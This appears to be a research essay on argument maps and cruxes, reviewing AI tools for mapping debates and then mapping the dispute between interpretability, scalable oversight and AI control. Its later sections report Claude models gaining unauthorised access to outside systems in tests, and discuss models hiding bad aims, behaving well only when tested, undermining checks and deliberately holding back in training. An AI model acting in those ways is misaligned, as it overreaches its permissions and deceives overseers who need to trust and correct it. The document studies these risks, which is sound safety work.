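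With language models, a group can now get a map without asking anyone to learn the format. In *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2025) describe a newer version that turns a meeting transcript into questions, positions and arguments. A moderator corrects the draft before it joins the online discussion. If the drafts are good, software could quickly do most of the work that took the Italian researchers 160 hours, but Anastasiou and De Liddo had not yet tested the drafts' accuracy.

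The moderator also sets in advance how many positions the software should extract per question (three to ten), how many arguments per position (one to four), and the balance between arguments for and against. These limits keep a map readable, but they can also change the impression it gives. If a meeting produces seven objections to a proposal and one weak reason for it, a map with one of each would make opinion look evenly divided and might leave out the most important objection. BCause can also identify the "most contested point" in a discussion, but that point may not be a crux, just as Priya and Tom's argument about soya drink was not.

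*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) proposes bringing AI in earlier, while people are still writing. One AI agent asks the writer about gaps and assumptions, a second draws a personal map of the writer's reasoning, and a third merges everyone's finished text into a shared map. In the paper's example, a student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns". The first agent asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the complexity of the document. This is a good question, and asking it is close to looking for the student's crux. But the second agent enters the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing", with information overload as the reason. The student said only that collaborative documents *can* be confusing, especially large spreadsheets, so an opponent who saw only the map would attack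 a stronger claim than the student made.

The student can correct a small error like this before submitting the map, but has to notice it first, and a neat diagram can look more authoritative than the sentence it came from. Guided Sensemaking describes a design and leaves the evaluation for later, though it cites earlier trials of AI facilitators built on IBIS. In one, the discussions were more comprehensive and the participants more satisfied. In another, people who brainstormed with AI agents had more ideas each and felt less hesitant about contributing than people in groups without AI. Both results are useful for meetings, but neither concerns how well opponents understood one another.

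Other researchers want to give participants more control over how AI represents them. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes letting each participant challenge up to three misleading clauses per round, with a higher limit for people with minority views. Anastasiou, De Liddo and Buckingham Shum (2026) argue that the people affected should help design such tools. Zaghouani's proposal is untested, but the same rule would be easy to adopt for a map of research agendas, since a few dozen researchers could each check every box with their name on it.

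### Changing a decision

None of these trials showed that a map changed a policy. The Italian participants voted at the end on which electoral law they preferred, but the organisers had already told them that the project was for research and would have little influence on the party's programme. According to Participedia, the project's effect on the party is unclear. Klein thought that the Deliberatorium didn't necessarily lead to more decisions but did help people generate ideas, which is odd because the forum in the trial produced nearly four times as many.

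People do change their minds after deliberating in ways that don't require an argument map. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in an organised setting. According to Zaghouani, about 70% of participants change their views when they believe that their voice matters. Zaghouani also describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that collects people's opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticisms. In evaluations with more than 5,700 participants, people preferred its statements to a human mediator's about 56% of the time, and the groups were less polarised afterwards.

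Neither method aims to find cruxes, though. The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that as many people as possible will endorse, and its critics worry that such a statement can hide a conflict of values. Supporters of interpretability and control could most easily agree on a text that left out the premise they disagree on, which is the one a mapmaker would most want to find.

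## Can language models find the cruxes?

A careful map, such as the Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon dispute, can take thousands of hours to make. Alignment research moves quickly, so a map of its agendas that took a year to draw would mostly describe last year's dispute. A language model can read a long paper in seconds and redraw the map whenever somebody publishes a reply, but the map is useful only if it is right and includes the cruxes.

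### From an argument to a network

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to automate what the MTAIR team had done by hand. The system, AMTAIR, turns a text into a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, with probabilities, like those BARD's users built by hand. Each box has a table with one probability for every combination of answers in the boxes that point to it, so a box with three yes-or-no causes needs eight numbers. The arrows can't form a loop.

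When Meyer first asked a model to do everything in one go, half the boxes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and different runs gave different structures. Meyer then split the work into steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes an indented outline, with each effect above its causes.
2. Software turns the outline into a list of questions about probabilities.
3. The model answers the questions, and software builds the network from its answers.

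A person can check the outline before any numbers go in.

Meyer's test case was a short text saying that rain wets the grass, that a sprinkler does too, and that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The model found the right three boxes and three arrows, but its numbers were less reliable. It turned "usually don't" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains, and it set the chance of rain at 20%, although the text doesn't mention how often it rains. The results also list a 32% chance that the grass is wet and a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on. Those two figures seem to be swapped, because the network has the sprinkler on 1% of the time in rain and 40% of the time otherwise, which gives the sprinkler an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 32%.

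The harder case was the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that advanced AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 boxes and 29 arrows within minutes, after generating more than 100 questions about probabilities. One box is about whether developers deploy a system that may be misaligned:

| | The system deceives people | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
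| Strong incentives to build it | 90% | 75% |
| Weak incentives | 60% | 30% |

On these numbers, incentives matter more than deception. A reader can't tell whether Carlsmith would agree, because the model was told to estimate the probabilities. It used Carlsmith's figures where he had given them and estimated the rest itself. Some of the cruxes in this network may therefore come from the model's estimates rather than Carlsmith's views.

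In another part of the network, the chance of human disempowerment is 20.8%, and the chance of existential catastrophe is 95% if that happens and zero if it doesn't. These numbers imply a chance of catastrophe of about 20%, but the network lists it as 5%. Software could easily catch this kind of error by checking the arithmetic in every box, but a plausible number that the author never believed would be much harder to catch.

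To test how well people agree on such networks, Meyer had two people with experience in formal logic independently map a paper on the risks of near-term AI. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. The two people agreed on about 85% of the main causal links, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6 and differed by as much as 30 percentage points on one question. This fits the evidence from newspaper articles and student texts that careful mappers differ, and suggests they differ more over numbers than over structure.

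Meyer also reports that AMTAIR scored 0.75 to 0.80 on structure, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that 70% of its probabilities fell within 15 points of the experts'. These figures are rough at best, because Meyer calls the validation preliminary, and other parts of the thesis describe thorough testing as future work and give expected results in place of measured ones. The 15-point margin is also generous, since 5% and 19.8% would count as a match.

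Meyer expects that comparing several experts' networks would show which disagreements drive their conclusions, but did not try it. The networks also contain only causes and effects, because the model's instructions excluded purely logical support. The case for putting control before interpretability includes judgements about what is worth doing, which would have no obvious place in such a network.

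### Questions that move a market

A model could also skip the map and just propose a crux. In September 2026, Dai and colleagues used CruxBench to test eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the price of a "yes" serves as a rough probability. The test had three steps:

1. The model received a question and up to ten news articles, and wrote one crux that events should settle within a period of up to 30 days.
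2. A second model searched the news to decide how and when events had settled it. This matched human judgement in about 93% of a sample.
3. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after it.

For a price that moves from p to p′, the score in bits is:

p′ × log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

The score is zero if the price doesn't move. Dai and colleagues couldn't calculate a crux's value of information (VOI) directly, because that requires the prices after both a "yes" and a "no", and only one of those outcomes ever happens. But if market prices behave like consistent forecasts, the average score over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the average VOI. The score can be high even when news makes people less certain. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, people have learned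 a lot, and the score is 0.74 bits.

One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models generated similar questions about whether a suspect would be arrested or charged. When the police announced two arrests, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and the cruxes that the arrests resolved scored 0.135 bits each. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. The charges came four days later, after the price had moved, so that crux scored 0.002 bits. Someone who wanted to know whether the jewels would be returned might have found either question useful. The score therefore partly measures how well a model predicts the timing of news.

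| | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

The scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of the models' general capability, so more capable models seem to write better cruxes. But only the top three models' cruxes clearly scored higher than a crux that came due at a random moment, and the margin was narrow. One reason is that 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" simply because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, which seldom moved the price much.

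Luck also affects the scores. On whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.502 bits with a rather odd question, while Gemini's more sensible one scored 0.0007. One score that high adds 0.0017 bits to a model's average over 293 questions, more than half the gap between first and third place.

A further test gives better evidence that the cruxes were useful. Three other models forecast the market questions, then forecast them again after being told one crux and its answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better). Each of the eight models' cruxes reduced the score at least a little.

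None of the eight models is still a frontier model. Dai and colleagues used past events, so they had to exclude models that might have seen the outcomes in training. If the link with capability holds, today's best models should beat the random baseline by more, though eight models are too few to predict by how much. The narrow lead reflects how models of early 2026 performed and isn't a reason to think the task is beyond AI.

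The larger difficulty for research agendas is that no market sets a price on whether interpretability should come first. A market price also combines many people's beliefs. An event could change the price a lot and still leave two particular researchers disagreeing as much as before, so a high score on CruxBench wouldn't show that a question was a double crux.

### Can a model name its own cruxes?

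Someone who gets a recommendation from a model may ask which considerations it depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether the answer can be trusted. They had small GPT models forecast 59 games in an American college basketball tournament nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus about 30 times each. They counted a question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and its answer could have changed their conclusions. They looked for cruxes in three ways:

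- *In advance.* A model predicts which factual questions the forecasts will disagree about.
- *From one forecast.* A model reads a finished forecast and lists the premises it turns on.
- *From many forecasts.* A model reads the forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which they differ.

For example, before the Iowa State-Kentucky game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive. The forecasts differed over questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

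To compare two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and had software group cruxes together if the answer to one would settle the other. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. To estimate how much overlap would occur by chance, they kept the same groups, shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, and measured the overlap again. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two would contain both labels about 51% of the time after shuffling, a group of five would about 95% of the time, and a group of one never would.

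| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance did worse than chance in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events. Chance is a demanding standard here, because to reach it the advance list would have to look like a random sample from the same pool as the cruxes that actually divided the forecasts. A list of random facts about basketball would presumably fall well short of it too. The result shows that the two lists were about different things, which doesn't make the advance list worthless.

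The cruxes named in advance were also vaguer. About 91% of the cruxes found by comparing basketball forecasts stated a specific value, such as a number of turnovers, compared with 32% of those named in advance. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific cruxes, the models produced them, but the overlap stayed at about 17%.

Reading one forecast worked better than asking in advance, but it still missed many cruxes. In basketball, the cruxes from one forecast covered 29% of those found by comparing forecasts, while a random sample of the same size would have covered 38%. Two forecasts of a game gave about four distinct cruxes and nine gave 28, with no sign of levelling off. On Metaculus, the cruxes from one forecast did about as well as a random sample, and the number of distinct cruxes seemed to settle at around five.

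Comparing many forecasts finds more of the points on which forecasts differ than the other two methods do, but this result was almost guaranteed because Reber and colleagues used the comparison's results as the standard for judging the other two. They counted every crux equally, so their results don't show how much a missed crux would have changed the forecast. They also did not test whether the longer list helps a person decide.

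Their definition also excludes any assumption that all the forecasts share, however important it is. Suppose every forecast of whether an airline will go bankrupt is based on the assumption that it has plenty of cash. That assumption doesn't count as a crux, even if news that the cash had run out would reverse every forecast. It clearly is a crux by Sabien's test, which is whether something would change someone's mind. Some of the cruxes that models named in advance may have been shared assumptions like this one.

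These models were mostly small and are also behind the current frontier. Reber and colleagues found a similar gap with three open models from other families. A model was at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts, so it seems to have had little special insight into its own reasoning.

### What this suggests about people

A researcher asked "What is your crux?", much like a model asked in advance, may name a sensible consideration that has little to do with how they actually reason through a case. Some participants in the 2023 forecasting study similarly misjudged how much AI policy would affect their estimates.

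The experiment can't show that people are as bad at this as the models were. A model starts afresh with each forecast, and its forecasts differ partly because of random sampling and partly because they draw on different reports or search results. A researcher who has defended the same view for ten years has had time to learn which objections weaken it. A colleague can also press them on whether they would change their mind, and see whether they do when the evidence arrives.

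Comparing many arguments could still be useful for people. A mapmaker could collect several cases for control, by different researchers or by one researcher over several years, and compare them in pairs. If two supporters of control disagree about a premise, then people can support control without agreeing on that premise. A better candidate for a double crux is a premise on which supporters of control agree with one another but disagree with supporters of interpretability. The podcast study compared opposing arguments in a similar way, but nobody asked the guests whether the models had found the right points.

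### Maps of a model's answer

Software can also draw a map while a model is answering. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system from November 2026 that adds an argument map to each answer. Other models judge the map, and if most of them reject it, the first model repairs it. In some kinds of map, users can change the numbers and see how the conclusion changes.

In one example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request that month. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its supporting reasons aren't connected to the claim. In the repaired map, the case for accepting gets a rating of 40%. The researcher raises the figure for their spare capacity from 60% to 90%, and the rating rises to 52%. After the researcher submits the change with a note, the model drops an objection about other commitments, and the rating rises to 63%.

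Changing one premise to see whether the conclusion moves is a direct way to look for a crux, and far quicker than redrawing a map by hand. But the 52% is calculated from the boxes on the map, so it only shows what matters on the map. Nowak and colleagues point out that the map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. The model might have leaned towards declining for a reason that isn't in any box. Finding such a reason is a task for interpretability research. The later rise to 63% is also hard to interpret, because the system instructs the model either to adopt a user's changes or to justify keeping its original map, and a model may simply go along with the user.

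Drawing maps didn't make the models' answers much worse. Across three sets of test questions and two models, accuracy with a map ranged from about 5 points below ordinary written reasoning to 3 points above it. Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared the judges with human raters or tested whether the maps help people spot errors. The GRAPHIONALE experiment suggests that maps might help, at least when the reasoning is verbal.

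### A dispute between scientists

Language models have also helped with a dispute between real opponents, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described in June 2026 in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display. Two camps of psychologists disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

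The researchers used language models to extract and organise each side's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments to test them. The scientists refined the designs, preregistered their plans and ran two experiments. They varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

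This is some of the best evidence that people can find a double crux with a model's help and that answering it can bring them closer. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration that had no AI, so the scientists might have found the same disagreement by themselves. The dispute was also narrow, and an experiment could test it directly. Supporters of two alignment agendas could use a model in the same way to list and organise their claims, but they would find it harder to design an experiment whose result both sides accept as relevant to what to fund.

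Mellers and colleagues suggest that AI can also act as an impartial observer, which makes a collaboration seem fairer to both sides. That would be more awkward in a dispute about AI control, because control researchers think people should not yet trust this kind of system.

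## Mapping the dispute between interpretability, scalable oversight and control

Unlike the psychologists who disagreed about minority faces, supporters of the three alignment agendas often aren't giving rival answers to the same question. "Interpretability" names a kind of work, not a claim that people can accept or reject, so a mapmaker has to turn each agenda into a claim before drawing the map.

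The map needs a stronger claim than "interpretability is worth doing", because many supporters of control would agree with that. A better claim is that *the next unit of effort*, such as one researcher's work for a year, *does the most good in interpretability*. Supporters of scalable oversight and control can make the same claim for their own agendas, and unless there is a tie, at most one of the three is right. "Good" needs a definition, since researchers use "alignment" for several goals, and Jha and colleagues ask them to state the background commitments behind their own usage. In the map below, "good" means lowering the chance that AI systems with bad aims do catastrophic harm.

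Agendas seldom come with a claim like this. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a 2020 reading list, objects that most agendas explain which problems a group will work on and why someone should solve them, but give little reason to work on those problems before another group's. It calls for a map showing which events would make a line of work irrelevant, and suggests that people in the field probably agree about most of the premises.

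Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a prominent essay published in April 2025, has the same gap. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls interpretability "arguably more important" than the constant release of new models and urges other companies to spend more on it. He doesn't compare it with scalable oversight or control, so a supporter of control could accept most of the essay and still want the next researcher to work on control.

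A commenter on Nanda's (2025) *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* made a more direct comparison. Nanda had argued that interpretability should be one defence among several. The commenter pointed out that people may also want to convince others that they have found a deceptive model, or to use the model safely anyway. Interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either goal, the commenter wrote, "which makes it a worse target for research effort". An argument map could include both this claim about priority and the reason for it.

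The words "next unit" also matter. Suppose one funder thinks that tools for reading models have a 60% chance of being reliable in time, and that another year of work would raise this to 61%. A second funder puts the chance at 20% but thinks the extra year would raise it to 30%. The second funder is more pessimistic about interpretability but has more reason to fund it. So confidence that an agenda will succeed doesn't show that it should come first, and can even be a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

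### A map of the three cases

The map below reconstructs the three cases from what supporters and critics have written. Some supporters would no doubt want to change it. Each main claim needs its own tree.

- Main claim: the next unit of effort does most good in *interpretability*.
  - Reason, in four parts: a model's behaviour can hide bad aims; tools for reading its internals will be reliable in time; more effort now would make this noticeably likelier (unstated); the same effort would do less good elsewhere (unstated).
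    - Objection to the second part: time is short.
- Main claim: the next unit of effort does most good in *scalable oversight*.
  - Reason, in four parts: people will have to train and check models on work they can't judge alone; with AI help, overseers can judge such work; more effort now would make this noticeably likelier (unstated); the same effort would do less good elsewhere (unstated).
    - Objection to the second part: a model's behaviour can hide bad aims, even from assisted overseers.
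- Main claim: the next unit of effort does most good in *control*.
  - Reason, in four parts: a model's behaviour can hide bad aims; outer safeguards will hold long enough to matter; more effort now would make this noticeably likelier (unstated); the same effort would do less good elsewhere (unstated).
    - Reason to prefer this to slower work: time is short.

Cottier and Shah's diagram had arrows from hypotheses to research approaches, but no box for comparing the approaches. Every tree here includes that comparison, and supporters offer less evidence for it than for any other part.

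The layout shows that supporters of interpretability and control both need the premise that behaviour can hide bad aims, so that premise can't be a double crux between them. It might divide either group from someone who favours scalable oversight, although that person could also accept the premise and expect good oversight to prevent bad aims from developing.

### Hidden aims

Amodei argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide when developers are looking for deceit. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. But he also wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both groups.

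There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers' tests don't resolve this, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

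Today's models may also be the wrong ones to examine. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about future ones. More evidence that current models are aligned would probably not reassure him much. The box on the map should therefore specify which models it is about, because otherwise two people could put opposite answers in it without disagreeing.

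Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) publicly argues the opposite case at length, that particular models are *not* hiding dangerous aims. It sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims with subclaims and limitations. This is close to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case is in effect an argument map with "this system is safe here" at the top, and people often draw it as one.

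*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to Anthropic's report, explains how the report's claims fit together. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment it might have missed. It divides the severe misalignment it might have missed into two kinds, one that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere and one that would appear only in some contexts. For each, the risk is roughly the probability of the misalignment multiplied by the harm it would do and the probability that nobody stops the harm.

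The first of the eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour. The guide calls this claim the most important, yet it doesn't appear in any of those products. Several other claims depend on it because they treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, but this is good news only if Anthropic would have detected it. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

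METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

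The review supports the premise that behaviour could hide bad aims, but doesn't show that it does. METR's reassurance was based on what the models couldn't do, so it will weaken as they improve. Supporters of interpretability could cite this as a reason to look inside models, and supporters of control as a reason to strengthen the safeguards.

### Tools for reading models

Amodei's own figures suggest that researchers had found only a small share of a model's "features", patterns that stand for recognisable concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

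His dates are just as awkward. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, in which case the tools would be at least three years late. Anthropic's official goal was the more modest one of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

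Amodei treats the gap as a reason to hurry. Someone who accepts every date in his essay could instead treat it as a reason to fund work that will be ready sooner. The two would disagree about whether extra effort can close the gap, which is one of the unstated premises on the map. Amodei also argues that partial success counts, because each advance makes it somewhat easier to find problems. If he is right, "reliable in time" is stronger than his argument requires.

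Anthropic has tried interpretability tools in an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of the tools. This shows that the tools can help with an investigation, but it would be better evidence for the agenda if teams without them had failed.

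Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic. He doesn't think current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise", but he still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one layer of defence. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he said his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chose goals that it could test on today's models. He pointed to Anthropic's work on a model's awareness of being tested, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

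In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors that read one kind of information from a model's internal activity. The interviewer, Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

Amodei's and Nanda's statements about whether the tools will be reliable are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic could meet its goal of catching most problems by 2027, and Nanda could still be right to doubt that anyone will get high reliability on superintelligent systems. The ambitious version of the premise isn't a crux for Nanda, because he has given it up and still works on interpretability. A mapmaker should split the box in two, with one for tools that are reliable by themselves and another for tools that add something useful to other checks.

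### Judging work beyond one's own ability

The premise behind scalable oversight is easier to test, because researchers can use questions they know the answers to and judges who don't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of this kind, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. In another condition, a single model argued for the statement the researchers had assigned to it.

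| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, with a single model arguing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the drop in the last row isn't. People began below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, they still did only about eight points better than chance. They finished nine points above the people who had heard one side, but they had started ten points below them and so had more room to improve.

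People who saw a debate on the question they had to answer judged correctly 61% of the time, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could perhaps rely on those and send the rest for further checks.

This supports the premise, but on an easier problem than the one that worries supporters of scalable oversight. The judges had to choose between two short factual statements. Overseers of a capable research model may have to assess weeks of work on a question whose answer nobody knows, and the TASTE study found that even safety researchers often disagreed about short research proposals. The mixed results for AI judges also matter, because people can't read every debate. Training may make debate work better or worse. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which debate training made models less likely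 to exploit flaws in how others graded them, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

Supporters of debate have mapped its weak points themselves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, three of them from the UK's AI Security Institute at the time and one from there and the Centre for the Governance of AI, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument that it is safe has four co-premises:

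1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small in use, because training continues.
4. In this setting, that many errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Each depends on further claims. The first requires evidence that the model isn't deliberately holding back in training, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. The second requires that a debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. It also requires human judgements without large systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the most challenging parts.

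Buhl and colleagues mark possible reasons for failure on the diagram as "defeaters", much as an argument map marks objections. One defeater is that some true statements may be impossible to defend step by step, because people know them only from having seen many examples. They think this is especially likely in AI research, where good plans depend partly on taste. They leave the evidence box blank for any claim they have no evidence for, including the claim that holding back is the main way training could go wrong, which they call "mostly a hunch". They don't think anyone could currently make a strong argument from the sketch.

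A supporter's own list of missing evidence is better material for finding cruxes than an outsider's reconstruction. Buhl and colleagues have already shown which parts of their case would fail if somebody proved that one of the blank boxes could never be filled. But their sketch argues that a future system could be safe, not that the next researcher should work on debate. A blank box might be a reason to fund the missing research or to give up on it.

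*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more generally. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas work on AI has mostly used them to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, since Buhl and colleagues wrote it before the system existed and used it to choose research questions.

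### Outer safeguards

The case for control depends on whether good safeguards work and whether companies put them in place. Recent events are evidence about both.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic and its testing partner had meant to keep the tests off the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Staff didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

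Containment failed because of a mistake in the set-up, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well a correctly built safeguard would perform. They do show that people can set up a basic safeguard incorrectly and take months to notice. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards at all. In its October review, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report.

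Given evidence that companies neglect safeguards, a sceptic can reasonably doubt that control will work in practice, while a supporter can reply that an extra researcher achieves most on neglected work. The effect of this evidence on the main claim therefore depends on whether companies would use what the researchers produced.

People also disagree about how to classify the incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a crisis for alignment. They propose a middle ground between this view and that of cybersecurity specialists. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes, in a list of criticisms, a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as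 evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

The incidents can be read as evidence that models may have bad aims, or as evidence against the premise that outer safeguards will hold. Someone could accept both readings, and a map can show this by linking the incidents to both premises. Readers could then see whether two people disagree about what happened or about what it is evidence for.

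### How much time is left

The premise that time is short has strong support. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that AI agents could recreate complex programs, including some that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. This is a problem for any safety argument that depends on models being unable to do something.

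In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, the models could arrive earlier than in forecasts like Amodei's, and perhaps the interpretability tools could too.

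The claim that time is short isn't a double crux, even if the evidence for it is strong, because supporters of all three agendas can agree on it, much as Tom agreed that Priya wanted to lose weight. They draw different conclusions from it. Amodei wants more people to work on interpretability now, whereas a supporter of control may want measures that companies can use this year.

How much time there is also depends partly on what people decide. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training to improve safety, and that some researchers and company leaders now favour slowing AI development. In 2025 Amodei supported export controls on chips partly because a lead of a year or two over China would give democracies time to work on interpretability. A binding agreement to slow down could therefore change the choice between agendas without any new result in safety research,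 and it would most help ambitious work that progresses slowly.

### The swap test

Two people using this map may disagree about several premises at once. The *swap test* estimates how much of their disagreement about the conclusion each premise explains. It replaces one person's probability for a premise with the other's and measures how much the first person's probability for the conclusion changes.

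Suppose Ada wants to assign the next researcher to interpretability and Ben doesn't. Both apply the test to a factual claim in the case for interpretability, that it will expose a dangerous model that behavioural tests would miss. To keep the arithmetic simple, the claim has only two co-premises, which are independent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour can hide bad aims | 0.8 | 0.6 |
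| Tools for reading internals will be reliable in time | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both (the two multiplied) | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The gap between them is 0.36. Starting from Ada's numbers, there are two orders in which to swap in Ben's:

- *Hidden aims first.* Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the result from 0.48 to 0.36, a fall of 0.12. Replacing 0.6 with 0.2 for the tools then lowers it to 0.12, a fall of 0.24.
- *Tools first.* Replacing 0.6 with 0.2 lowers the result from 0.48 to 0.16, a fall of 0.32. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 for hidden aims then lowers it to 0.12, a fall of 0.04.

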